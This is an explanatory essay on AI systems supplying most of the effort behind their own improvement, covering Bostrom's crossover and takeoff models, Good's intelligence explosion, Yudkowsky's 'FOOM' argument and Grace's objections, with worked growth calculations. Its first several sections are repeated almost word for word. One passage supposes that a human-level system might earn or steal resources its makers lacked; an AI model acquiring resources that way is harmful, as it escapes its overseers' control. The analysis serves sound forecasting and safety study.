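# Self-amplifying optimization power: when an AI system supplies most of the effort of its own improvement

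## What does it mean for an AI system to supply most of its own optimization power?

People improve AI systems by writing code, gathering data and testing new designs, and AI systems now do part of this work themselves. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "optimization power" to mean the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. If the system supplies much of that effort, each improvement to it also adds to the effort behind the next improvement. Bostrom called the point where the system supplies more optimization power than everyone else "crossover", and argued that progress could become very fast beyond it.

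Suppose a research group of a hundred people builds language models. Much of their work concerns training, the process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on set tasks. Inference means running a finished model. Training, inference and the group's experiments all use computing power, or compute. The group therefore looks for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half the compute is enough to reach the same capability. These gains can be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at a factor of 700 in seven years. The group also builds a scaffold around the model, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks.

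At first the group's AI does a tenth of this work, drafting short pieces of code and finding bugs. A few years later the group has the same hundred people, but the AI supplies three-quarters of the useful effort. It writes nearly all the code, runs the experiments and suggests many of the next ones. Real companies have made part of this shift. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

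### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he remarked that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In the passage that Vernor Vinge reprinted in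 *Technological Singularity*, Good also called it the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's date was wrong, which doesn't affect his argument, but his use of "unquestionably" does weaken it. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good's explosion needs the design step to repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. But even an endless chain of better machines can produce only a small total gain. If the second machine beats the first by ten points on some scale of ability, the third beats the second by five, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine will ever be more than twenty points above the first. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good on these grounds, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become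 harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

Bostrom's equation makes room for this objection by putting the difficulty of improvement in the denominator:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is all the effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from the project's staff, from outsiders whose published work the project can use, or from the system itself. This effort is weighted by quality, so one good idea can count for more than a month of careless programming. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to get a given improvement. Bostrom said the expression is only qualitative until someone settles how to measure its terms, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence or design effort.

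Suppose the hundred people supply 90 units of effort a year, their AI supplies 10, and each point of capability takes 20 units to gain. The group then gains 100/20 = 5 points a year. An upgrade that doubles the AI's contribution raises the total to 110 units and the gain to 5.5 points a year, a speed-up of 10 percent. In the later period, the people still supply 90 units but the AI supplies 270, for a total of 360. Doubling the AI's contribution now raises the total to 630 units, a speed-up of 75 percent.

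The AI's share of the effort (10 percent at first, 75 percent later) determines how much total effort rises when the AI's work improves. Economists would call this share an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a point still takes 20 units of effort, the later group's 360 units produce 18 points a year instead of 5. But if the easy ideas are gone by then and a point takes 72 units, the group gains 360/72 = 5 points a year, the same as when people did nearly everything.

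Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, marked the equation "true by definition" in the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014). That seems right, because recalcitrance can be worked out from the effort and the rate of progress, so no observation could refute the equation. A forecast needs further claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change as systems approach and pass human ability, and these are the claims people dispute.

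### Where crossover falls

Bostrom defines crossover as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. In the units above, this happens when the AI's contribution passes 90. The system doesn't have to edit its own files, since Bostrom treated designing a successor as equivalent to self-improvement. This matters because AI companies today mostly train new models instead of rewriting old ones.

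Grace offers another wording, that the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs, and tests it on Google. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent perhaps half a percent of their working time searching, the improvement would save them about 0.05 percent of their working time, and Google's next improvement would arrive slightly sooner. But if Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, and all of these became 10 percent better at once, the staff might be close to 10 percent more productive, and Google would have reached crossover. The example also suggests an answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to every tool that helps to make better tools. Most tools do contribute to their own making, but they do only a tiny share of the work.

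Crossover is best read as one point in a gradual increase. The fraction of an improvement that a system gets back equals its own share, so it rises only from 49 to 51 percent when the own share does. Bostrom allowed for this in a note, saying that there may be no sharp crossover point, only a period in which the system overtakes the outside researchers on one kind of task after another.

Bostrom placed crossover among three other milestones. The first is the human baseline, where a system roughly matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a rich country. Bostrom wrote that a system "may" pass crossover next. The system then matches the combined intellectual capacity of all humanity. The last milestone is strong superintelligence, a level vastly above that.

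A system could reach the first two landmarks, the human baseline and crossover, in either order. The human baseline is the ability of one ordinary adult, which Bostrom fixed at its 2014 level so that the standard would not change. Crossover depends on how much the system contributes to its own improvement compared with everyone else working on it. One more ordinary adult would add almost nothing to a laboratory of a hundred specialists, so a system could reach the baseline and still supply very little of the effort. A system with uneven abilities might instead reach crossover first, doing most of the work of AI research while still failing at things any adult can do.

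Crossover also depends on the amount of outside effort. An AI that contributes 100 units has passed it in the group above, where people contribute 90, but the same AI would be far short of it at a company whose staff contribute 10,000.

Grace observes that if crossover is just above the human baseline, only the feedback that follows it is a concern, but if it is far above, the speed of progress before crossover matters more, and that progress still depends mostly on people. Bostrom expected the system's share to grow as its abilities did. Grace found the overall case for a quick transition unconvincing, and considered its most controversial step to be the assumption that progress before crossover will either be explosive by itself or have only a short way to go.

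Bostrom called the transition from the human baseline to superintelligence the takeoff, and he classified takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try different policies and train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so its outcome depends almost entirely on earlier preparations. The takeoff's length is separate from its date, so someone can expect human-level machines to be a long way off and still expect a quick takeoff. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

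### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that AI now does most of the work of building AI would suggest crossover, but its truth depends on how one counts the work. Lines of code are easy to count but don't measure quality. When Anthropic published its figure of 80 percent, it also reported that Claude remained well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a much lower Anthropic figure of 26 percent for the share of research and development work that AI completed in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

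A deeper difficulty is that human and machine effort do not simply add up. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, illustrates this with farming. Without farmers, output would fall by 100 percent, since tractors do not run farms. Without machines, it might fall by well over 90 percent, so each side seems to supply nearly everything. Cotra gets around this by comparing the two losses. AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people.

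Parity is the nearest modern counterpart to crossover, but a group can pass crossover without reaching parity. Suppose people in the research group above do a quarter of the work, all of it decisions that no AI can make. The group is past crossover if we count effort, but it has not reached parity by Cotra's test, because all the work would stop without the people. I know of no reason in Bostrom's definition to prefer either verdict, and claims about who does "most" of the work are hard to assess without a stated test.

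## What does it mean for an AI system to supply most of its own optimization power?

People improve AI systems by writing their code, gathering their data and testing new designs, and AI systems now do part of this work themselves. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "optimization power" to mean the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. If the system supplies much of that effort, each improvement to it also adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom called the point where the system contributes more than everyone else combined "crossover", and argued that progress could become very fast beyond it.

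A hypothetical research group of a hundred people builds language models. Much of their work concerns training, the process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on set tasks. Running a finished model is called inference. Training, inference and the group's experiments all use compute, meaning computing power, so the group looks for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half the compute is enough to reach the same capability. These gains can be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. The group also builds a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks.

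At first the group's AI does a tenth of this work, drafting short pieces of code and finding bugs. A few years later the group has the same hundred people, but the AI supplies three-quarters of the useful effort. It writes nearly all the code, runs the experiments and suggests many of the next ones. Real companies have made part of this shift. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

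### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), remarking that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In the passage reprinted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological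 Singularity*, Good also called it the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The date was wrong, but that doesn't affect the argument. The word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good's explosion needs the design step to repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. But even if every machine is better than the last, the total improvement can be small. Suppose the second machine beats the first by ten points on some scale of ability, the third beats the second by five, and each later gain is half the one before. Then no machine will ever be more than twenty points better than the first, however long the process continues. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good on similar grounds, arguing that an explosion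 may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

Bostrom's equation makes room for this objection by putting the difficulty of improvement in the denominator:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is all the effort applied to improving the system, whether it comes from the project's staff, from outsiders whose work the project can use, or from the system itself. Effort is weighted by quality, so one good idea can count for more than a month of careless programming. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom called the expression only qualitative until someone settles how to measure its terms, and researchers still have no agreed unit for intelligence or design effort.

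Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hundred people supply 90 units of effort a year, their AI supplies 10, and each point of capability takes 20 units. The group then gains 100/20 = 5 points a year. An upgrade that doubles the AI's contribution raises the total to 110 units and the gain to 5.5 points, a speed-up of 10 percent. In the later period, the people still supply 90 units but the AI supplies 270, for a total of 360. Doubling the AI's contribution now raises the total to 630 units, a speed-up of 75 percent.

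The AI's share of the total effort, 10 percent at first and 75 percent later, determines how much that total grows when the AI's work improves. Economists would call this share an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a point still takes 20 units of effort, the later group gains 18 points a year instead of 5. But if the easy ideas are gone by then and a point takes 72 units, the group gains 360/72 = 5 points a year, the same as when people did nearly everything.

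Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, called the equation "true by definition" in the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014). That seems right. Recalcitrance can be calculated from the effort and the rate of progress, so no observation could refute the equation. Forecasts therefore require further claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change as systems approach and pass human ability, and those are the claims people dispute.

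### Where crossover falls

Bostrom defines crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work others do on it. In the units above, the AI reaches crossover when its contribution passes 90. It need not edit its own files, because Bostrom treats designing a successor as equivalent to self-improvement. This matters because AI companies make much of their progress by training new models.

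Grace offers another wording, that a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and applies it to Google. Suppose Google makes it 10 percent faster to find things with its search engine. Its employees spend perhaps half a percent of their working time searching, so the improvement saves about 0.05 percent of their working time, and Google's next improvement arrives slightly sooner. Now suppose Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, and all of these became 10 percent better at once. The employees might then be close to 10 percent more productive, and Google would have reached crossover. The economist Robin Hanson asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to other tools that help to make better tools. The example suggests an answer, which is that many tools do contribute to their own improvement but do only a tiny share of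 the work.

Crossover, when a system's own share of optimization power passes one half, is best read as a marker in a gradual change. A system with a 49 percent share gets back 49 percent of an improvement, and one with a 51 percent share gets back 51 percent. Bostrom allowed in a note that there may be no sharp crossover point, only a period in which the system overtakes the outside researchers on one task after another.

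Bostrom listed crossover as one of four milestones. The first is the human baseline, where a system roughly matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. The second is crossover, though Bostrom wrote only that a system "may" pass it. At the third, the system equals the combined intellectual capacity of all humanity. The fourth is strong superintelligence, which is vastly above that level.

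A system that can think like a person could not necessarily take over its own development, so the first two landmarks are distinct. The human baseline compares the system with one ordinary adult, a standard Bostrom fixed at 2014 so that it would not move, while crossover compares it with everyone else working on it. One more ordinary adult would add next to nothing to a laboratory of a hundred specialists, so a system could reach the baseline and still supply very little of the effort. A system with uneven abilities might also reach crossover first, doing most of the work of AI research while still failing at things any adult can do.

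The crossover point also depends on how much outside effort there is. An AI that contributes 100 units has passed it in the group above, where people contribute 90, but the same AI would be far short of it at a company whose staff contribute 10,000.

The distance between the human baseline and crossover determines which arguments matter. Grace observes that if crossover is just above the human baseline, only the feedback after crossover is a concern. If crossover is very hard to reach, the speed of progress before it deserves more attention, and that progress still depends mostly on people. Bostrom expected the system's share of the optimization power to grow with its abilities. Grace was unconvinced by the overall case for a quick transition, and considered its most controversial step to be the assumption that progress before crossover will either be explosive by itself or have only a short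 way to go.

Bostrom called the transition from the human baseline to superintelligence the takeoff, and sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try different policies and train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so its outcome depends almost entirely on earlier preparations. Someone can expect human-level machines to be a long way off and still expect the takeoff to be quick. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one.

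### Four claims that are easy to run together

Whether the claim "AI now does most of the work of building AI" means that crossover has occurred depends on how one counts the work. Lines of code are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure quality. When Anthropic published its figure of 80 percent, it also reported that Claude remained well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a much lower Anthropic figure from a different count, in which AI completed 26 percent of the research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

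A deeper difficulty is that human and machine contributions do not simply add up. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of farming. Removing all the farmers would cut output by 100 percent, since tractors do not run farms, but removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, so each seems to supply nearly all of the output. Cotra therefore compares the two losses. She says AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would.

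Parity is the nearest modern counterpart to crossover, but a group can reach one without the other. Suppose the people in the research group above do a quarter of the work, and that quarter consists of decisions no AI can make. The group is past crossover if we count effort, but it has not reached parity by Cotra's test, because the work would stop without the people. Bostrom's definition does not settle which test is right, so anyone who claims that AI does "most" of the work needs to say which test they are using.

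Full automation of AI research is a stronger claim. Cotra dates it to the point when the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter, and admits that this threshold is arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different condition, automatability, in which AI on its own can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company that met this condition might still keep its researchers because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly.

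Recursive self-improvement has the least settled meaning of the four. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which is nearly the same as full automation. Ord applies it to any process in which AI helps build better AI, even if people do almost all the work or the gains soon taper off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, records uses of "self-improvement" ranging from a model revising its own answer to systems conducting research on their own.

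Ord's broad sense is more useful because it leaves open how much of the work the AI does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a necessary condition, that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. A model that revises an answer doesn't meet this condition if it ends up no more capable than before. Neither does an AI that does nine-tenths of the work of giving a chatbot a more pleasant voice, if the new voice makes it no better at research. The AI's share of the work therefore doesn't determine whether the improvement is recursive, and recursion can be under way even when the AI does only a tenth of the work.

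The fourth claim, self-sustaining acceleration, means that the growth rate of AI capability rises with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. None of the other three claims entails it. Suppose the AI in the example supplies all 360 units itself and every gain makes it a better researcher. If a point of capability initially takes 72 units and that requirement rises in step with the AI's effort, the system gains 5 points a year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Acceleration depends on whether capability feeds back strongly enough to outpace the rising difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly places the start of self-amplifying progress at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Acceleration could begin before crossover. For example, if the AI's own share were 40 percent and recalcitrance stayed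 constant, it would be enough for each one-percent gain in capability to raise the AI's contribution by three percent, since total effort would then grow by 1.2 percent.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion because authors use it for different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth from AI that builds better AI. Steady exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so a process could be an explosion by the second definition without accelerating in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Most discussions use the phrase for something in between, a speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less.

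## Why would the system's own share grow once it reaches human level?

A system that has just reached the human baseline may supply very little of the effort behind its own improvement. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expected that to change. Success at human level would draw in people and money, and their work would raise the system's abilities until the system itself became the main source of further progress. The argument of his fourth chapter runs roughly like this:

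1. A system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the optimization power applied to it, divided by its recalcitrance.
2. When a system reaches the human baseline, its promise becomes obvious and people put more effort into improving it.
3. As the system becomes more capable it contributes more effort itself, until it passes crossover.
4. Beyond crossover, any gain in capability brings a roughly proportional gain in the effort behind the next one.
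5. Meanwhile recalcitrance falls, stays level or rises only moderately.
6. So the step from the human baseline to superintelligence will probably take years at most, and perhaps much less.

### Where the extra effort comes from

If a system looks promising before crossover, the staff may work harder, and the project may hire more researchers and buy more compute. Bostrom thought effort would increase most if human-level AI came as a surprise, because a small project could then become the focus of research worldwide, although some of that research would go into its competitors.

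People probably would respond this way, but it is less clear how much that would speed up progress, since money helps only if it buys useful work. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace looked for evidence in renewable energy, a field she picked before seeing the data. Funding in the OECD countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress, some of which were close to straight lines. This is only one field, and research funding can take many years to produce results, but it is a reason not to assume that progress would rise as sharply as investment.

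Extra outside effort lowers the system's own share at first. The share rises only if the system's contribution grows faster than everyone else's. The main reason to expect this is that software is easy to copy. Given enough hardware, a program with one adult's abilities could run as thousands of copies, and each copy could run faster on a faster machine. Bostrom adds in a note that the copies would need some coordination to benefit fully from their numbers.

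In the chapter's box on kinetics, he writes the condition for crossover as

$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

where the last term counts only the outside work that reaches this particular system. For a project that works in complete isolation the last term is close to zero, so its system would pass crossover at a lower level of ability, with less help in getting there. Bostrom also says the inequality should hold "across all significant dimensions of improvement". Read strictly, this means that a company whose AI did three-quarters of the work would still be short of crossover if people made every decision about which experiments to run. Most discussions, and the worked example below, simplify by adding all the effort into one number.

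### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

Improvement usually gets harder as people use up the easy gains. To argue that AI near human level would be different, Bostrom pointed out that difficulty can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges are easy to find and the next pieces are harder, but the last ones go in quickly because so few places remain.

Something similar could happen with algorithms. Researchers might be missing only one idea for human-level AI, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it. Bostrom imagined a system that combines special-purpose methods with a general reasoner and performs as well as whichever part gives the better answers. Improving the reasoner makes no visible difference while it is the weaker part. Once it overtakes the special-purpose methods, the whole system improves as quickly as the reasoner does, without anyone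 working harder. Bostrom also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks wide to people but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI might cross it in a month or so.

A commenter under Grace's summary objects that the two-part system and the misjudged scale show only how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high. This seems right, because the general reasoner was improving all along. Its makers would still be surprised, but their surprise wouldn't mean that the work had become easier. The commenter grants that a last missing idea is possible, but adds that this seldom happens on a large scale and could be said of any technology. Bostrom concluded that it is hard to predict how difficult it would be to improve the algorithms of a human-level system.

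He was more confident about what he called content, the knowledge and skills in a system as opposed to its basic design. His example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagined a distant successor that could read as well as a ten-year-old child, at about TextRunner's speed. It would know much less than an adult but think faster and remember more, so it might be about equal to an adult overall. Within a few weeks it could read the whole Library of Congress, which would make it at least weakly superintelligent without any change to its algorithms.

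Hardware offers another quick gain. Bostrom estimated that if the first human-level program ran on a single personal computer, a million dollars would be enough to scale it up by a factor of thousands. Custom chips might multiply that by another ten or a hundred, and new chip factories would add more after several years. He used "overhang" to mean text or computing power that already exists when a system first becomes able to use it.

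### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose outside effort stays at 9 units a year, and the system's own effort equals its intelligence $I$, which starts at 1. Intelligence here simply means the amount of useful research effort the system can supply. The own share is then

$$\frac{I}{9+I}$$

which is 10 percent at the start and passes one half when $I$ passes 9. If $R$ is the recalcitrance, the system improves at the rate

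$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{9+I}{R}$$

In every case, $R$ starts at 10, so the system initially gains one point a year, a growth rate of 100 percent.

With constant recalcitrance the solution is $I = 10e^{t/10} - 9$, and the system reaches crossover after 5.9 years. By then it is gaining 1.8 points a year instead of 1, but it is nine times as capable, so its percentage growth has dropped from 100 percent a year to 20 percent. Percentage growth slows because the outside effort stays constant, while the system's own effort grows in proportion to its capability. As the system's own effort becomes nearly all of the total, growth levels off at 10 percent a year.

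If recalcitrance falls as $10/I$, the result is very different. The own share itself now grows exponentially:

$$\frac{I}{9+I} = 0.1\,e^{0.9t}$$

The system's share reaches one half after 1.8 years and 100 percent after 2.6 years. The share can be 100 percent only if $I$ is infinite, so the equation must stop describing any real system before then. Percentage growth rises from the first day, long before crossover.

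If recalcitrance rises as $10I^2$, the system takes 156 years to reach crossover. By then it is gaining about a fiftieth of a point a year, and its growth keeps slowing even though it now supplies most of the effort to improve itself.

| Recalcitrance | Time to crossover | Yearly growth rate at the start | Yearly growth rate at crossover | What follows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $10$ | 5.9 years | 100% | 20% | Growth slows toward 10% a year |
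| $10/I$ | 1.8 years | 100% | 180% | $I$ goes to infinity nine months later |
| $10I^2$ | 156 years | 100% | 0.25% | Growth slows toward zero |

In all three cases, crossover comes at $I = 9$, and growth shows no special change at that point. The system's own share rises because the system keeps improving while the outside effort stays fixed. Bostrom's claim that the share will grow is therefore much easier to defend than his claim that progress will be fast.

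A large increase in outside funding delays crossover only slightly. If outside effort rises from 9 to 90 and recalcitrance stays constant at 10, the system's own share starts at about 1 percent instead of 10, and crossover moves up to $I = 90$. The system gets there in 6.8 years, about a year later than before, and is ten times as capable when it does.

In one of the two cases in Bostrom's box on kinetics, the system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance is a constant $k$, so $dI/dt = I/k$ and intelligence grows exponentially. The constant-recalcitrance example above approaches this case as the outside effort becomes negligible. Growth can be extremely fast if $k$ is small, and Bostrom thought intelligence might double in seconds in some scenarios. But the percentage growth rate stays constant, so this is not self-sustaining acceleration.

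His other case has recalcitrance falling as $1/I$. He supposes that a constant outside effort has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months and that the system then reaches crossover, which doubles the total effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and the equation gives infinite capability at 18 months. In this kind of model, the time from crossover to infinity always equals the doubling time that the outside effort would have produced alone, which is why the example in the table needs nine months.

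The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that recalcitrance falls this way. Bostrom gets it by supposing that constant effort produced steady doublings, roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical trend of computing power per dollar doubling about every 18 months. In a note he concedes that effort was not constant, since the semiconductor industry kept adding investment and staff, though he suggests that progress in software might make up the difference. If effort had grown as fast as the capability it produced, the same steady doublings would imply constant recalcitrance, and the calculation would give ordinary exponential growth with no infinity. Bostrom offered both cases only as illustrations. Later researchers have tried to measure how quickly ideas for improving AI get harder to find, which is a better basis for choosing between them.

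### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from the history of intelligence. His essay "Recursive Self-Improvement" (2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013) starts by observing that natural selection built the human brain and that people then used it to build science and technology. Writing, schools and laboratories made people better at solving problems but did not change the brain's basic design. In Bostrom's terms, human minds have supplied almost none of the optimization power behind their own design.

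A capable AI could use some of its work to improve itself. Writing a chess program would leave it no cleverer, but if it found a better method for storing and recalling memories than the one it uses, it could install that method in itself and bring a better memory to the next problem. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond each year, which gives a steady income, and reinvesting it, which gives exponential growth. He warns that no equation this simple can describe a real self-improving AI.

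Yudkowsky's evidence that the reinvestment would be worthwhile comes from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and tries small changes more or less at random, but it doesn't seem to have run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to human brains. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human intelligence required a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. Yudkowsky argued that if natural selection, working at a steady pace, could improve brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, a process that gets smarter as it goes should do far better.

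Yudkowsky thought some self-improving programs would not take off. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can process its own code and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but repeating this gains nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected such systems to "either flatline or FOOM", his word for a very rapid rise far beyond human ability, because steady progress at a pace humans could manage would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

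In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expressed the same idea with a number $k$, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. For an AI, it would be the further improvement that results from each unit of improvement. The process keeps growing if $k$ is above 1, but if $k$ is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. This is what happened in the earlier chain of machines, where $k$ was 0.5. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of only 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. Yudkowsky says he means this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

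Yudkowsky also asked how capable an AI must be to start the process. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough, but Yudkowsky thought this requirement was far too high, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper. An AI might make cruder improvements than a human researcher but make many more of them, and use each one at once in its search for the next. He also allowed that AI might be like a mouse trying to redesign mice, which would probably do no better than chance. People would then have to do nearly all the work until the system could compete with human computer scientists, and its own share would stay close to zero for a long time before rising quickly as it approached that level.

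The evolutionary evidence is weaker than the conclusion Yudkowsky draws from it. He concedes that the fossil record is hard to quantify, that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, and that evolution and engineers almost certainly face different difficulties. He also considers that humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly through language, which let knowledge build up across generations. A species can acquire language only once, so this gain might not repeat. He answers that humans may have realized only a small part of this gain, since they can't copy skills directly from one head to another as AI systems might.

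The choice between stalling and exploding also seems to leave out intermediate paths. When recalcitrance rises as $10I^2$ in the worked example, the system slows down but never stops, and after crossover its intelligence grows roughly with the square root of time. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of $I$, the system would gain more points every year while its percentage growth fell. Neither result depends on finely tuned numbers. Yudkowsky could reply that most such paths would look either motionless or very sudden on a human timescale, but that depends on the actual speeds, which his evidence doesn't establish.

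### Grace's objections and the gains already used up

Grace's ten-step version of Bostrom's argument shows that the argument depends on low recalcitrance both on the way to crossover and between crossover and superintelligence. The step Grace found most controversial is that a system improving quickly must either explode before crossover or be close to crossover. That step concerns the first of these two periods.

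The worked example shows how this could fail. If the outside effort is 999 units instead of 9, and a point takes 1,000 units at the start, the system again begins by gaining one point a year, but its own share is 0.1 percent. With constant recalcitrance it takes about 690 years to reach crossover, without explosive growth along the way, compared with 5.9 years when it started with a tenth of the effort. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$, crossover comes after 6.2 years. Two systems can therefore start improving at the same speed but reach crossover centuries apart, depending on how much they contribute at the start and what happens to recalcitrance. Bostrom gives no numbers for either. A comment under Grace's summary similarly objects that people put more effort into promising projects all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world.

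Another comment there disputes the easy gains from reading and more hardware. A human-level system that could read at great speed would probably have read most of the internet on its way to that level, and if more hardware was cheap and useful, the project would probably have bought it earlier. Developers use whatever improvements they can get, so these gains should be largely gone by the time a system reaches human level. They are also one-off gains, like those from reading the Library of Congress for the first time.

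One possible answer is that a system below human level can't use these resources, perhaps because it can't really read. One reply in the discussion is that Bostrom would then have to explain why the ability to read should arrive so suddenly. A human-level system might also earn or steal resources that its makers lacked, though this would matter much more to a few people in a basement than to a project with a government's budget.

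The history of language models since 2014 supports the objection about reading. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text from the start, because the models acquire their abilities by predicting text. GPT-2 had learned from millions of web pages by 2019, when no model could do a researcher's job. General ability grew out of reading, the reverse of the order in Bostrom's example. A model that reaches human level will therefore not have a whole library left to read. It may still gain something from content, since a better model could learn more from the same text, and companies hold private documents that no model has seen.

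The hardware argument still partly holds. Companies train their leading models on enormous clusters of specialized chips, so a million dollars won't buy such a model thousands of times more computing power. Bostrom couldn't rule out a slow takeoff partly for this reason, since the first human-level system might come from a large project whose expensive supercomputers would be hard to scale up. However, training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained a new model can then run a great many copies. In the original worked example, going from one copy to ten would raise the system's effort from 1 to 10 and take it past crossover in a single step, if ten copies did ten times the useful work. But companies already run many copies of weaker models, so the step would be that abrupt only if copies of the previous model had been of little use in research.

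## Could one system outweigh the rest of the world's work on it?

Almost no organization makes most of what it uses. A software company writes its own programs, but other firms built its computers, supply its electricity and wrote the operating systems its programs run on. Most of the ideas in its programs also came from outside. An AI project that passed crossover would be very unusual, because it would have to produce more of the inputs to its own improvement than everyone else supplies.

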